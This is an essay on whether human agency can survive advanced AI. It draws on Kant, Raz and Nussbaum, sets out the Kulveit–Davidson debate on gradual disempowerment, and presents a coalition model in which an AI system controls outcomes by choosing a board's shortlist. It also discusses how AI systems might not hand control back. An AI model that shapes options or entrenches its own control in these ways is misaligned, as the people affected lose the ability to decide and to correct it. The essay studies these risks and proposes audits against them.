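# Can Human Agency Survive Advanced AI? Resources, Planning, Information and Exit as Conditions of Control

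## What makes someone an agent rather than an object?

Human agency is the capacity of people to form purposes, act on them and so change what happens. Philosophers have long discussed how people can lose it, usually to tyrants, slaveholders or bad luck. Advanced AI, meaning AI systems that do most economically and politically important tasks better or more cheaply than people, could leave people with their current comforts, or new ones, but no longer deciding anything that matters. This possibility used to appear mainly in novels and thought experiments.

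Ana is a hypothetical payroll clerk whose employer has automated her job. The state pays her enough each month to live on. One company's AI assistant handles her money, her plans, her news and her applications to public offices. It pays her rent on time and fills in her forms without mistakes, and Ana is mostly content. Others are looking after her reasonably well, but what would have to be true for her to also be running her own life?

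### Agency, autonomy, freedom and welfare

These four words overlap so much in ordinary speech that someone who shows Ana has one of the things they name can easily assume she has the rest.

It takes fairly little to count as an agent. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) describes agency as a profile of seven capacities, each of which comes in degrees, rather than giving a single definition. A system with a high degree of agency represents its surroundings and its possible actions, has goals, assigns expected values to those actions, chooses among them, plans ahead, learns when results differ from expectations, and does all this without outside control. A robotic vacuum cleaner that maps a room and switches itself on when dust builds up has a little agency in this sense, though nobody would say it leads a life of its own.

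To be an agent in the sense that matters here, a person must also be able to affect what happens in her life through her decisions. Suppose Ana has excellent judgement, but others submit her forms and move her money in the same way whatever she concludes. She would then be an object of management, whether they arranged her life well or badly.

Chai and Railton hold that a system counts as solving problems itself, rather than having chance or outside manipulation solve them for it, partly because it keeps adjusting to the results of its own actions. Suppose the housing office rejects Ana's application and the assistant corrects and resubmits it overnight. Ana gets the flat but doesn't learn what was wrong with the application. After a few hundred such episodes, she may no longer understand how her own affairs work, though she has lost no right and suffered no harm that she would notice.

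A person is free to act when nothing stops her and, on some accounts, when she also has the means to do what she wants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* distinguishes this from autonomy, which concerns whether her wants are independent and authentically her own. A smoker who has cigarettes and faces no objections is free to smoke, but if he wishes he didn't want to, he lacks autonomy in that respect. Autonomy can describe a whole person or one area of a life, so he may still be autonomous in other areas, such as his friendships.

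Different fields use the word "autonomy" differently. Engineers call a machine autonomous when it works without intervention. Bioethicists often define autonomy as agency, in the thin sense of a capacity for intentional action, combined with independence from controlling influences. *Smoking & autonomy* uses this definition. In the fuller sense needed for Ana's case, autonomy means directing one's own life over long periods by motives one can call one's own.

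Welfare, or how well a life goes for the person living it, can be high even when autonomy is low. In *Autonomy and Options*, Wall imagines someone who has hardly any significant options but happens to lead just the kind of life she wants. She is satisfied, but she did not choose this life and cannot shape it. Conversely, a patient who refuses life-saving treatment exercises her autonomy but severely harms her other interests.

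How much the gap matters depends on what autonomy is worth. Wall treats autonomy as one ingredient of well-being among several, good for a person whether or not she cares about it. That seems to leave open that enough of the other ingredients could outweigh it. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) claims that no reward can adequately compensate for the loss of autonomy. It recalls the old argument that if a slave could be happy without autonomy, there was no reason to free him. The claim that no reward is enough is hard to defend as a general rule, since people give up some autonomy for pay every working day and few of them think that no wage could compensate for it. It is much more plausible for the permanent loss of nearly all autonomy, as in slavery.

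### Persons and things

The modern contrast between agents and objects owes most to Immanuel Kant. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he divided beings into things, which have a price and serve as means to someone's ends, and persons, who have dignity and are ends in themselves. Kant thought it wrong to use people merely as means, as if they had no ends of their own. He did not object to using people as such, since anyone who buys bread uses the baker.

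Kant distinguishes persons by their ability to govern themselves by reasons. *Human autonomy, technological automation (and reverse)* discusses the passage in which he compares a will without real freedom to a turnspit, a device for roasting meat that turns by itself once wound up. Kant was making a point about determinism, but Ana's question does not depend on it, because autonomy as Wall understands it does not require exemption from cause and effect. The turnspit is still a fair picture of someone mechanically carrying out a plan that others started.

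Kant calls being governed by something other than oneself heteronomy. *AI Systems and Respect for Human Autonomy* collects his examples, which include blindly obeying authority and giving in to one's whims without asking whether one ought to. The article adds that even if a person has every capacity for self-direction and everyone respects it, she still lacks part of autonomy if she never exercises it. On this view, Ana is not fully autonomous if she accepts each recommendation without reading it, even if all the recommendations are sound.

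P. F. Strawson's *Freedom and Resentment* (1962) shifted attention from what people are to how others regard them. It contrasted the ordinary attitudes of people who deal with each other, such as gratitude, resentment and forgiveness, with what Strawson called the objective attitude. To take the objective attitude is to see a person as an object of social policy, someone "to be managed or handled or cured or trained". Strawson allowed that this attitude can include pity and even some kinds of love, but it excludes reasoning with the other person. One can talk to him and even negotiate with him, but at most pretend to reason with him.

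Strawson thought that everyone sometimes takes this attitude to normal adults, as an aid to policy or a refuge from the strain of involvement, but that being human, we cannot usually keep it up for long. An automated benefits office is under no such strain and could keep up the equivalent indefinitely.

Strawson's distinction suggests a rough test for Ana. Suppose she objects to the budget the assistant has drawn up. The assistant might treat her objection as a reason that could show the budget to be wrong, or as a symptom of dissatisfaction that calls for a gentler tone and a small concession. The words on her screen could be the same in both cases.

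*Objectification* (Nussbaum, 1995) contains the most detailed inventory of what treating a person as a thing involves. Feminist writers had used "objectification" mainly about sex, but Nussbaum identified seven distinct notions that the word covers. She called it a loose cluster-term and declined to say whether any one notion is enough on its own. One of her examples, Marx's account of workers under capitalism, is a useful comparison because Ana's pattern is nearly the reverse.

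| Treating someone as | Marx's workers, as Nussbaum reads him | Ana |
|---|---|---|
| a tool (instrumentality) | Yes, though with some lingering awareness of their humanity | Hardly: the company earns a little from her, but nobody needs her work |
| lacking self-determination (denial of autonomy) | Yes, and this is crucial | Yes, wherever the office and the assistant settle matters without her |
| lacking agency or activity (inertness) | No: their value lies in their activity | Yes: the arrangement runs whether or not she does anything |
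| interchangeable (fungibility) | Yes, with other workers and at times with machines | For the benefits office, yes; the assistant tailors everything to her |
| open to being broken into (violability) | Nominally protected, with a slow erosion of health | Physically safe, though the company can read most of her private affairs |
| property (ownership) | Not exactly, but they lose the product of their labour | No |
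| without feelings that count (denial of subjectivity) | Yes | No: the assistant tracks her moods closely |

Nussbaum thinks turning people into instruments is especially problematic because once someone counts as a mere tool, the other abuses follow easily. Papadaki (2012) examines this special wrongness in *Understanding Objectification*. Ana's case gives some reason to doubt that it accounts for every way of treating a person as an object. Hardly anyone has a use for her. She risks becoming more like another of Nussbaum's examples, a Monet painting, which its owners treasure and protect but which has no say in anything. Nussbaum holds that we may treat the painting, pets and small children as lacking autonomy, but not merely as tools.

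Nussbaum herself suggests a possible reply, without quite committing to it, which is that treating someone as an end in herself does require recognising her autonomy, at least if she is an adult. If so, caring for Ana as one would for a Monet falls short of respecting her, even when nobody exploits her.

Strawson and Nussbaum both describe someone regarding or treating another person as an object. In Ana's case, a legislature sets the transfer, a company chooses the defaults and software does the rest, and nobody involved needs to think of her as an object. This is a good reason to define an object as a person whose decisions make no difference, and to treat other people's attitudes only as evidence.

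### Raz's three conditions

Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), asked what it takes to be part-author of one's own life. A person is only part-author because circumstances also shape much of anyone's life. Raz gives three conditions, which Penner, in *Taking Raz Seriously*, locates in the person, her surroundings and her relations with others. She must have the mental abilities to form fairly complex intentions and plan how to carry them out, she must have an adequate range of options, and she must be independent, that is, free from coercion and manipulation. Having the abilities is not enough, because Raz says, in a passage quoted in *Dominating Risk Impositions*, that a person "must actually use" them to choose what life to have.

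Raz bases most of his argument about options on two invented cases. The Man in the Pit has fallen into a hole and will spend the rest of his life there. He has enough food and, once he gets used to the pit, does not suffer. He can choose when to eat, whether to sleep and whether to scratch his ear. The Hounded Woman lives on a small island with a fierce animal that constantly hunts her. She needs all her wit and stamina to stay alive and never gets to think about anything else. Raz concludes that neither has an autonomous life, because the man has only trivial choices and the woman has only desperate ones. An adequate range of options has to include choices with large and lasting consequences, small everyday ones, and a fair spread in between.

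A generous system and a harsh one might both fail Ana, for opposite reasons. The generous one could leave her in something like the pit, choosing her films and dinners while the assistant and the benefits office together decide where she lives, what she trains for and how much she has. The harsh one could leave her nearer to the island, with all her attention taken up by keeping a transfer that the state reviews every month.

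Wall also uses the man in the pit to argue that options matter to autonomy in their own right. Some philosophers locate autonomy wholly inside the person, in her capacities and the structure of her desires. Manipulation is a problem for this view, because someone else could steer a person whose psychology is in perfect order. A natural repair is to also require independence from other people, but this doesn't account for the man in the pit. Nobody pushed him in or tricked him, and he still cannot lead his life on his own terms. A person can therefore lose autonomy even if no one has wronged her.

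More options are not always better. Wall points out that some options are enticing, meaning that people tend to take them once they are available, even if they had resolved not to. Adding such an option can set back a person's autonomy. An assistant with years of Ana's records could fill her screen with choices and still make it fairly predictable which ones she takes.

Raz held that bad options contribute nothing to the value of autonomy, so on his view Ana loses nothing of value when the assistant hides options that are truly bad. *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* calls his claim too strong, and Wall argues that some people cannot have an adequate range of options without access to some that are immoral in some respect. If these critics are right, Ana may lose something, and in either case somebody else has decided what counts as bad.

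Philosophers also disagree about how much it matters whether other people or circumstances narrow someone's options. *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* reads Raz's account as deeply relational, so that coercion does damage that a rockfall would not, even if both had the same effect on a person's options. Wall thinks philosophers commonly overstate the difference. AI systems make the dispute harder to ignore because it is unclear whether the limits they impose count as the work of other people or as circumstances. A default in Ana's assistant may come from a deliberate business decision, or from a training process whose results nobody chose in detail.

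Unlike coercion and manipulation, domination does not require anyone to act. A person is dominated when another party can interfere with them at will, whether or not that party does so. This is why the philosopher Philip Pettit counts even a kind master's slave as unfree. If the company behind Ana's assistant can close her account or rewrite its terms without answering to anyone, it dominates her even while it does neither.

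One might object that Ana agreed to all this, since she picked the assistant and could have picked another. Wall discusses the same problem in John Stuart Mill, who called polygamous marriage among Mormons a form of slavery while accepting that the women entered it freely. An autonomous life might require only that a person chose it autonomously at the start, or it might require that she go on making her own decisions. Wall adopts the second view because the first ignores how much future autonomy a single choice can destroy. He adds that binding commitments are one of the main ways people lead lives of their own, so his view can set limits on them but cannot forbid them altogether. Handing one's tax return to software is presumably within those limits, while handing over everything, with no practical way back, is more likely to fall outside them.

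### Feeling in control and being in control

Ana may well feel that she is in charge when she compares the assistant's three plans and picks one. Wall describes someone who deliberates over several options and chooses the one she thinks best, unaware that it was the only one open to her. She did just what she would have done with a real choice, but on learning the truth she would judge that something significant had been missing, because autonomy also depends on what would have happened had she decided differently. Surveys of whether people feel in control can therefore miss a loss of autonomy altogether.

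A harder case comes from a distinction that Wall takes from the economist Amartya Sen. A person might get whatever she would choose, and get it because she would choose it, without herself controlling whether it happens. An ideal AI assistant would put its user in roughly this position. Wall concludes that such a person lacks control over her life. The obvious objection is that her preferences do determine the outcome, which looks like a kind of control.

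The objection has force, but it blurs the difference between preferences and decisions. A decision is something Ana does, and she can think it over, reverse it and learn from it. A preference that a system infers from her records can guide her life without her doing anything. If the system also supplies her news and suggestions, it helps form the preferences it then satisfies. Ana would come closer to real control if she could see what the system had inferred about her and overrule it, and if overruling it changed what happened next.

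### One person's control and everyone's

Individual agency is a person's control over her own life, while collective agency is people's capacity to make and revise decisions together about shared institutions and the future. Chai and Railton note that an organised group can consist of agents and also be capable of agency itself, and that the group can fare quite differently from its members.

A competent autocracy might leave Ana rich, well informed and free to live as she likes, but give her no influence over the laws. She would have a lot of individual agency, but there would be almost no collective agency. Conversely, a town might vote in a fair referendum to put every household's affairs under one AI system. The town's collective agency would be fully intact, but its citizens would have used it to give up most of their control over their own lives.

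Separate free choices can also produce an outcome that nobody chose. Suppose that Ana and most of her neighbours sensibly let an assistant deal with the benefits office. Fewer people visit the office's counter, so the office closes it. Now everyone has to go through an assistant, including the neighbour who never wanted one. Each person exercised individual agency, but nobody who could decide whether the town should keep a counter was ever asked to.

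### Four proposed conditions

Under one proposal, Ana and her neighbours would need four things to remain agents. Resources of their own should let them refuse an offer or an order without risking their livelihood. Long-term planning, which the philosopher Michael Bratman puts at the centre of human agency, should let decisions made in different years add up to a life they have directed. Information they can check should keep those decisions based on facts and not controlled by whoever supplies the information. The ability to leave a service, an employer, a group or a state, which the economist Albert Hirschman called exit and paired with voice, should let them escape a bad arrangement and give those who run it a reason to improve it.

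This list draws on separate literatures, not a single canonical text, and its items do not match Raz's conditions one to one. Planning falls under his condition of mental abilities, checkable information protects against manipulation, and resources and exit support both the range of options and independence. The capabilities approach of Sen and Nussbaum, which asks what people are really able to do and be, leads to longer lists.

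The proposal would fail if someone plainly ran her own life while lacking one of the four conditions, since that condition would then be unnecessary. Monks, for example, own nothing, and it would be odd to call all of them objects of management. The proposal would also be incomplete if someone had all four and her decisions still changed nothing important. The most likely omission is a say in collective decisions, since money, plans, sound information and the ability to leave do not by themselves give Ana any influence over what her country does.

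## How could people lose control of the future without an AI takeover?

*Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes how people could lose control of the future slowly, without AI systems outwitting or overpowering them. Firms, governments and households replace people with AI systems one task at a time, mostly for sensible reasons, until people have little influence left over the economy, culture or the state. No AI system has to seek power for this to happen, and nobody has to plan it. The benefits counter in Ana's town, which closed because enough residents had stopped using it, is a very small example.

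### The argument in six premises

Kulveit and colleagues make their case one domain at a time. Reduced to its logic, it runs roughly like this:

1. Economies, cultures and states have served ordinary people partly because they needed people's labour, consent and attention.
2. Advanced AI can replace most of what people contribute, at lower cost or higher quality.
3. Competition rewards the firms, states and media producers that make the replacement.
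4. Once institutions no longer need people, the formal powers people still hold, such as votes, property and consumer choice, are too weak to keep those institutions serving them.
5. Losing influence over the economy, culture or the state makes it harder to keep influence over the other two.
6. After enough of this, people can no longer reverse it.

Someone could accept the first three premises and still picture a pleasant society in which machines do the work and people vote on how to spend the proceeds. Premises 4 and 6 rule that out, so the argument depends mostly on them.

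The AI researcher Tom Davidson objected to much of this in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which he called very rough notes. Kulveit and some of his co-authors replied underneath, and the informal exchange shows fairly precisely where the two sides disagree.

Premise 1 is about the past. An employer who needed Ana to run the payroll had a reason to keep her reasonably content, and a government that needed taxes and soldiers had a reason not to ruin the people who supplied them. One participant in the discussion observed that even terrible governments have mostly not starved or killed a large share of their citizens, and thought this held only while the citizens were economically indispensable. States also support people whose work they don't need, such as pensioners and severely disabled children, but pensioners vote, most workers expect to become pensioners, and disabled children usually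 have parents who work. People who live without wages are the closest evidence of how people fare when their work isn't needed, though nearly all of them live in societies that still depend on other people's labour. The premise is hard to deny because it is qualified by "partly".

Davidson accepts a cultural version of this argument. Cultures have had to keep their members productive, and therefore alive, which has limited how strange or harmful a culture could become. That limit disappears once AI does the work.

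Premise 2 more or less follows from the definition of advanced AI, so anyone who doubts that such systems will exist can reject the argument at this point. Kulveit and colleagues mean the premise broadly, and include decision-making, art and even companionship among the things machines would supply more competitively than humans.

Military and political strategy offers some support for premise 3. The experiments in *AI as Strategist* (2026) suggest a future in which AI agents make dozens of moves a day against each other and human decision-makers may become helpless observers. A general who insisted on approving each move would then be slower than an opponent who didn't. Experiments cannot settle how real governments would behave, but these suggest a pressure to give up such approval, and a firm whose managers deliberate for a week faces a similar pressure.

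Davidson points out that competition rewards handing over work, not ownership. A person can compete perfectly well by letting AI systems make as much money as possible for her and never checking on them. This is a good objection to the idea that competition would transfer wealth to AI systems, but it doesn't refute premise 3, because the person in his example has stopped making the decisions. She has kept the proceeds, and premise 4 is about what they would still allow her to control.

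### Owners, voters and their AI advisers

Davidson's economic objection is that people own the capital. If AI systems earn no wages, all income is capital income and goes to human owners. If they earn wages, competition among systems that anyone can copy may push those wages down to the cost of running them, leaving the systems nothing to save. Governments could also tax AI income at more than 50% and give the money to people. One reply was that companies face competition too, and some still earn more than their costs and grow.

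Kulveit's main reply is that shares and tax transfers are worth something only while a state enforces them, so people who live on them depend more heavily on the state. Davidson answered that everything already depends on the state completely. A co-author of Kulveit's gave what seems the better argument, that someone who loses her savings but can still work will not starve, whereas a pensioner who loses her pension might. These arguments don't show that people would lose their property, only that they would have much less to fall back on if they did.

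The same co-author noted that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way at the time to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, three of the companies developing the most capable systems. Another participant thought this barrier would keep out most AI systems at least as effectively as it kept out most people. Davidson agreed and concluded that the likely winners were the humans with access to the best investments.

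People may have little control even over what they nominally own. Kulveit compares this to His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, the British tax authority, whose predecessors collected customs from about the thirteenth century. Early kings had a lot of say in what these bodies collected and could spend the money. Officials still collect taxes in the king's name, but he no longer decides what they collect or how the money is spent.

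Davidson expects people with money to stay in charge of culture because they remain the customers. He also expects that those whom AI exploits will visibly do badly, and that others will copy the people who flourish. Kulveit objects that this treats people's preferences as given, when culture largely forms them. He cites anonymous accounts run by people in India and Pakistan who have almost no economic power. These accounts often influence right-wing political discussion in the United States, including the views of people more than ten million times richer than those who run them.

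Davidson replied that AI systems producing culture would still have human owners. This helps only if the owners want something better than attention, and a co-author pointed out that people already produce clickbait for money. Another participant was more hopeful, and suggested that the court of Louis XVI read Voltaire because few equally witty writers flattered the aristocracy. If AI makes wit easy to produce, content that favours people might need only a small share of the resources to be about as engaging as its rivals, and people might then prefer it. This argument depends on engagement levelling off as resources increase, and nobody in the exchange had data on whether it does.

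Davidson finds it hardest to see how those at the very top could lose power. A fairly small number of people run the leading states and AI companies. They deal with each other repeatedly, would badly want to stay in control, and could ask truthful AI advisers what was coming. Kulveit thinks this misdescribes large organisations, whose nominal heads are often closer to servants than masters. If a government's AI systems serve the state as an institution, officials end up approving whatever the systems produce. If the systems serve the president personally, the republic has become a dictatorship, and Kulveit expects both the state and its citizens to resist that.

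Another co-author described how leaders might knowingly give up power. A leader could agree to let an AI system take over in a hundred years in exchange for being rich and powerful until then, and rivals would feel pressure to accept similar terms. Leaders who wanted to cooperate would also have to agree on how to divide the gains, and there is no clearly correct way to divide them.

The British monarchy came up repeatedly, since much still happens in the king's name without his deciding it. One participant objected that kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I was executed, James II was deposed, and later monarchs gave way partly because they had seen what happened to others. British history shows that monarchs can keep formal power after losing real power, but it gives little support to the idea that this happens without anyone noticing.

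Much of the remaining disagreement concerns the word "aligned". Kulveit uses it for AI that does what its developer wants and approves, and resolves conflicts between those wants in a way that isn't egregiously bad. He thinks people could gradually lose power to such systems. He grants that if "aligned" means something as demanding as doing what humanity as a whole would want on reflection, the convincing versions of his argument require misaligned AI. Davidson thinks even Kulveit's weaker kind of alignment would make gradual disempowerment much less worrying than AI that seeks power. He also suspects that a middling level of alignment would not last, because people could use millions of capable systems to improve it. One reply to him was that the safer systems might perform so much worse that competition would stop people from using them.

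Even AI perfectly aligned with its user would not be enough on its own to keep people in control. In Ana's town, each assistant served its user well, and the counter closed anyway. To prevent that, the residents would have needed a way to act together in time. Davidson hopes that AI will help people coordinate, and if someone had asked, the assistants might have helped the residents find a way to do so.

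Davidson guessed that a future in which people solve alignment but everyone still loses power is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. He then tried to build the strongest case for such a future and found it more convincing than he had expected. His estimate is informal, and it doesn't rule out a result nearly as bad for Ana, who owns no capital. If a few hundred owners and officials keep control of everything, humanity has technically kept its agency, but she and almost everyone else have lost their share of it.

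### Whether people would push back in time

Premise 5 is weaker than it looks, because close links between the economy, culture and the state make change faster and harder to contain but don't determine its direction. Davidson asked why the three would not reinforce each other for the better, given that they start out serving people tolerably well. A co-author agreed that they are closely linked and said only that the feedback could easily go the other way. In the argument, the direction is most likely set by the competition in premise 3, and Davidson accepts that ordinary economic competition could produce a culture that favours handing over control.

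He also makes the case for waiting, because a gradual process, unlike a coup or a sudden takeover, gives people time to respond. As the problem develops, they can understand it better than anyone can now and use powerful AI to deal with it.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) makes a sociologist's version of this objection. Jedlička argues that Kulveit and colleagues use only positive feedback, which strengthens a trend, and leave out the negative feedback that would slow it. The society they describe slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition, which is not how societies have usually treated disruptive technology. Jedlička borrows an image from the historian Alex Roland, in which an invention opens a door but people decide whether to go through it.

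People also react to what they expect. Jedlička's example is a bank run, in which customers wrongly believe a bank is failing, withdraw their money and cause it to fail. Similarly, fear of losing control to AI could set off movements, bans or conflicts well before anyone had lost much control. He calls this kind of disruption a social singularity, because the expectation of a technological threshold would cause it, whether or not the threshold was ever reached.

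Jedlička is probably right that events will not follow the smooth path in *Gradual Disempowerment*. But this shows fairly little, since a less smooth path can lead to the same outcome, and his own list of mechanisms includes lock-in, where early choices become very hard to undo. Strikes work because someone needs the strikers' labor. If premise 2 is true, people will lose strikes, one of their best tools of opposition, over roughly the same years in which they come to see why they need them.

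### Counting who can decide

If a good outcome depends on people acting in time, they need a way to tell how much control they have already lost. Moon and Boudreaux (2026) tried to provide one in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*. Alvin Moon is a mathematician and Benjamin Boudreaux a policy researcher at RAND, an American research organisation. Their model concerns collective agency, so it is of little help in working out what could be learned from records of individual conversations with an assistant such as Claude.

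The model builds on social choice theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* defines as the study of collective decision processes and procedures, including how individual inputs such as votes or judgements become a collective result. The model's central idea is the decisive coalition, a group whose agreement is enough to settle a collective choice. A decisive coalition is minimal if the loss of any member would stop it from being decisive.

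Moon and Boudreaux propose three measures:

- the distribution of decisive coalitions, which in a small committee comes down to asking which groups can settle a matter and how many of them there are
- the size of the minimal coalitions
- the composition of the minimal coalitions, and in particular how many of their members are people

They also identify three ways AI can reduce collective agency. People may lose their places in a decision (human disenfranchisement), AI systems may gain places (AI enfranchisement), or AI systems may shape which options reach the people who choose (agenda control).

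Suppose a five-person board runs the benefits office in Ana's town and decides by majority. Any three members can settle a matter, and there are 10 ways to choose three people from five, so the board has 10 minimal decisive coalitions. The table shows how this number changes as AI takes on different roles.

| Who votes | Minimal coalitions | Size of each | All human | Mixed | All AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
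| Five people | 10 | 3 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Three people, after the town abolishes two seats | 3 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Three people and two AI systems | 10 | 3 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| Two people and three AI systems | 10 | 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| Five people, with an AI system choosing the shortlist | 10 | 3 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

Giving two of the five seats to AI systems still leaves 10 possible three-member majorities, but only one of them is now all human. People still hold most of the seats, but they can act without an AI system's vote only if all three of them agree, whereas the original board could decide by three votes to two. With a third seat, the AI systems can decide a matter by themselves.

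If the town automates the work of two members and abolishes their seats, there are only three minimal coalitions, and two people are now enough to decide for everyone. Those two measures show the loss, but composition looks perfect because every remaining coalition is all human.

### Choosing the shortlist

The last row of the table is identical to the first, although the AI system in that case may be the most powerful participant.

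Say the board has to choose how residents will apply for benefits. It could reopen the counter, set up a telephone line with trained staff, or rely on AI assistants alone. Two members rank these options counter, telephone, assistants. Two others rank them telephone, assistants, counter. The fifth ranks them assistants, counter, telephone, because she wants to save money but thinks any staff the town pays for should meet people face to face.

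In a straight vote between two options, the counter beats the telephone by three to two. The telephone beats the assistants by four to one. The assistants beat the counter by three to two. Majority preferences therefore go round in a circle, a possibility that the Marquis de Condorcet described in the eighteenth century. An AI system that puts two of the three options before the board also picks the winner:

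- If it lists the counter and the telephone, the board reopens the counter.
- If it lists the telephone and the assistants, the board sets up the telephone line.
- If it lists the assistants and the counter, the board relies on assistants alone.

All five members vote freely and honestly in each case. Preferences often don't form a circle, but even when one option would beat every other, a shortlister can make another option win by leaving that one off the list.

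Counting coalitions can detect this if the count covers the whole procedure. Assume that the system must list at least two options. A group that wants to be certain of reopening the counter now needs any three board members plus the AI system, because the counter cannot win unless the system lists it. There are still 10 minimal coalitions, but each has four members, one of which is the AI system. A count of only the board members would miss this. The town could repair much of the damage by letting any two board members add an option to the list, since three members could then list the counter and vote it through without the AI system.

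In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), an interview, Boudreaux calls agenda control the subtlest of the three mechanisms, because people would not know about the options that AI had excluded. Clerks, chairs and party officials have always had some of this power. But a board member can usually ask a clerk what she left out, and the next town has a different clerk. If the same system drew up shortlists for hundreds of towns, they could all lose the same option at once, and no neighbouring town would be trying it out.

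### What the model leaves open

In the model's end state, a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. This means that one fixed group can settle everything, and nobody can settle anything without every member of that group. Moon and Boudreaux propose monitoring how far a society is from this point.

The condition is purely formal, so it fits very different situations. A single human dictator meets it, as Davidson's worry about concentrated power would suggest. A jury that must reach a unanimous verdict also meets it, because its only minimal coalition is the whole jury, yet nobody thinks jurors have lost their agency. Distinguishing these cases requires knowing who belongs to the coalition, how many others are outside it and whether those others can change the rules.

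Formal membership in a coalition can also be misleading. No bill becomes law in the United Kingdom without royal assent, so on paper the king belongs to every coalition that can pass one. But no monarch has refused assent since 1708. A researcher who looked only at the written rules would conclude that the monarchy had kept all its legislative power. If Kulveit is right that people could end up in the king's position, the written rules would be the least likely place to see it, so the measures would have to draw on what decision-makers actually do.

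Boudreaux suggests tracking over time how often people override AI recommendations, how long they have to decide, and whether a system handles one task or many. Override rates can be hard to interpret, since people might accept 99 out of 100 recommendations when the advice is excellent or when nobody is checking it. Planting a few deliberately bad recommendations would help distinguish these cases.

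The model describes how collective agency could erode and how to track that erosion, but it does not estimate how likely the erosion is or how soon it might happen. It therefore cannot settle the dispute between Kulveit and Davidson, though measurements over several years could show which of them was closer to the truth.

### Weak influence and permanent loss

People can have very little influence for a time and later get it back. *Human Empowerment in an AI Society* defines disempowerment broadly, as any case where people, or values they endorse, lose causal influence over decisions, infrastructure or the future. Disempowerment in this sense is common, and much of it has been temporary.

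Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, use a much narrower definition. Humanity is permanently disempowered only if it has lost meaningful influence over the long-term course of civilisation and has no realistic means of restoring it. Delegating decisions is not enough, since people routinely do so while keeping the power to change the objectives, the rules or the system itself. Failing to recover influence by a particular date does not mean the loss is permanent either.

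They separate two quantities. The first, H, is the influence people have at a given time, on a scale from 0 for none to 1 for strong influence. The second, Q, is the probability that people avoid permanent loss, given that some specified AI-driven process F takes place:

Q = P(no permanent loss of agency | F)

There is no agreed way to measure H or Q, but the distinction is still useful. A country under military occupation may have an H close to 0 and still have a good chance of governing itself again. The opposite combination is easier to overlook. Ministers might overrule AI systems every week, keeping H high, while the last engineers who could run the power grid without those systems retire and nobody trains replacements. If enough expertise disappeared this way across a society, Q could fall a long way before anyone felt less in control.

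Boudreaux gives three reasons why the loss of control might become irreversible. AI systems in control would have to decide to give power back, people might no longer have the skills to take over from them, and removing the systems from so many institutions would be costly and complex.

The first reason depends on something close to a takeover at the final step. Systems that never sought power would presumably give it up when asked, and Davidson says he is confused about why people could never regain control from such systems. Perhaps the people asking would disagree with each other, or the systems would answer to institutions that refused. Anyone who argues that the loss of control would be permanent has to specify which explanation they rely on. Cost, the third reason, explains delay better than permanence, since societies have rebuilt expensive institutions after wars.

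Loss of skills is the reason with the most theory behind it. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models a community in which good decisions require both general knowledge that everyone shares and knowledge of one's own circumstances. AI that acts on people's behalf gives them less reason to learn, and because the shared knowledge comes from individual learning, it shrinks too. According to the MIT Stone Center, which issued the working paper, moderately accurate AI can leave people better off in this model, while very accurate AI does more harm than good. There can also be a tipping point, since general knowledge takes continual effort to sustain. The model shows how people could lose the ability to take back control because their AI systems worked well. The result is theoretical and has not gone through peer review, and it doesn't show that any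 real community is near a tipping point.

### What Moon and Boudreaux recommend

AI developers already test whether new models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Moon and Boudreaux want researchers to add agency evaluations, which would test whether a system reduces the number of people in decisive coalitions, influences outcomes or shapes the options that people see. Boudreaux and his colleagues are developing "agency audits" that governments, companies and researchers could use with each new model. An audit would need to examine where people deploy a model as well as the model itself, because the same system could be harmless when it takes notes for a board but very powerful when it draws up the board's shortlists.

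Their second recommendation is a minimum level of human participation where the stakes are high, as in democratic government, military operations and critical infrastructure. How that minimum is defined would matter a good deal. Suppose the benefits board has three people and two AI systems, and needs four votes out of five to pass a proposal. Every decision then needs human support, because the systems can't pass anything by themselves. But the three people can't either, so the two systems could together block a good proposal that all three people supported. To keep people in charge, the threshold would have to let them pass proposals without the systems' support, as well as block them.

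Third, Moon and Boudreaux ask governments and organisations to record the human composition of decisive coalitions over many years, since no single change is likely to look alarming. They suggest the US National Institute of Standards and Technology could treat this composition as a measurable part of AI risk, alongside reliability and security. Other researchers use the same theory to design AI systems. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) treats a deployed AI system as a rule that turns many people's preferences into one outcome, and proposes judging such rules by the formal standards that social choice theorists apply to voting systems.

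The last recommendation is to test reversibility, meaning whether people can still take back a decision they have delegated. To keep that ability, organisations would have to retain enough human expertise, institutional knowledge and working procedures for deliberation. The benefits office could test this by switching off its AI systems for a week each year and asking its staff to decide the claims themselves. If they no longer could, the town would find out while the former staff were still around to teach them.

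## Are people already handing their judgement to AI systems?

The benefits office could find out in a week whether its staff still know how to decide a claim. It is harder to tell whether people like Ana are losing their own judgement, because nobody can switch off everyone's assistant and watch what happens. The largest attempt so far, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), analysed 1.5 million conversations people had with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of its four authors worked at Anthropic, and the other two were among Kulveit's co-authors on *Gradual Disempowerment*.

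### Disempowerment in a single situation

Gradual disempowerment concerns influence over whole institutions, which no chat log could show. Sharma and colleagues therefore studied something narrower that they call situational disempowerment. A prisoner has far fewer options than a millionaire, but either of them can understand his circumstances or be wrong about them, and either can act on his own values or on someone else's. The researchers count someone as situationally disempowered in so far as any of three things is true of her:

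1. she believes false things about the world
2. she makes value judgements that are not really her own
3. she acts, or others act for her, in ways that don't fit her values

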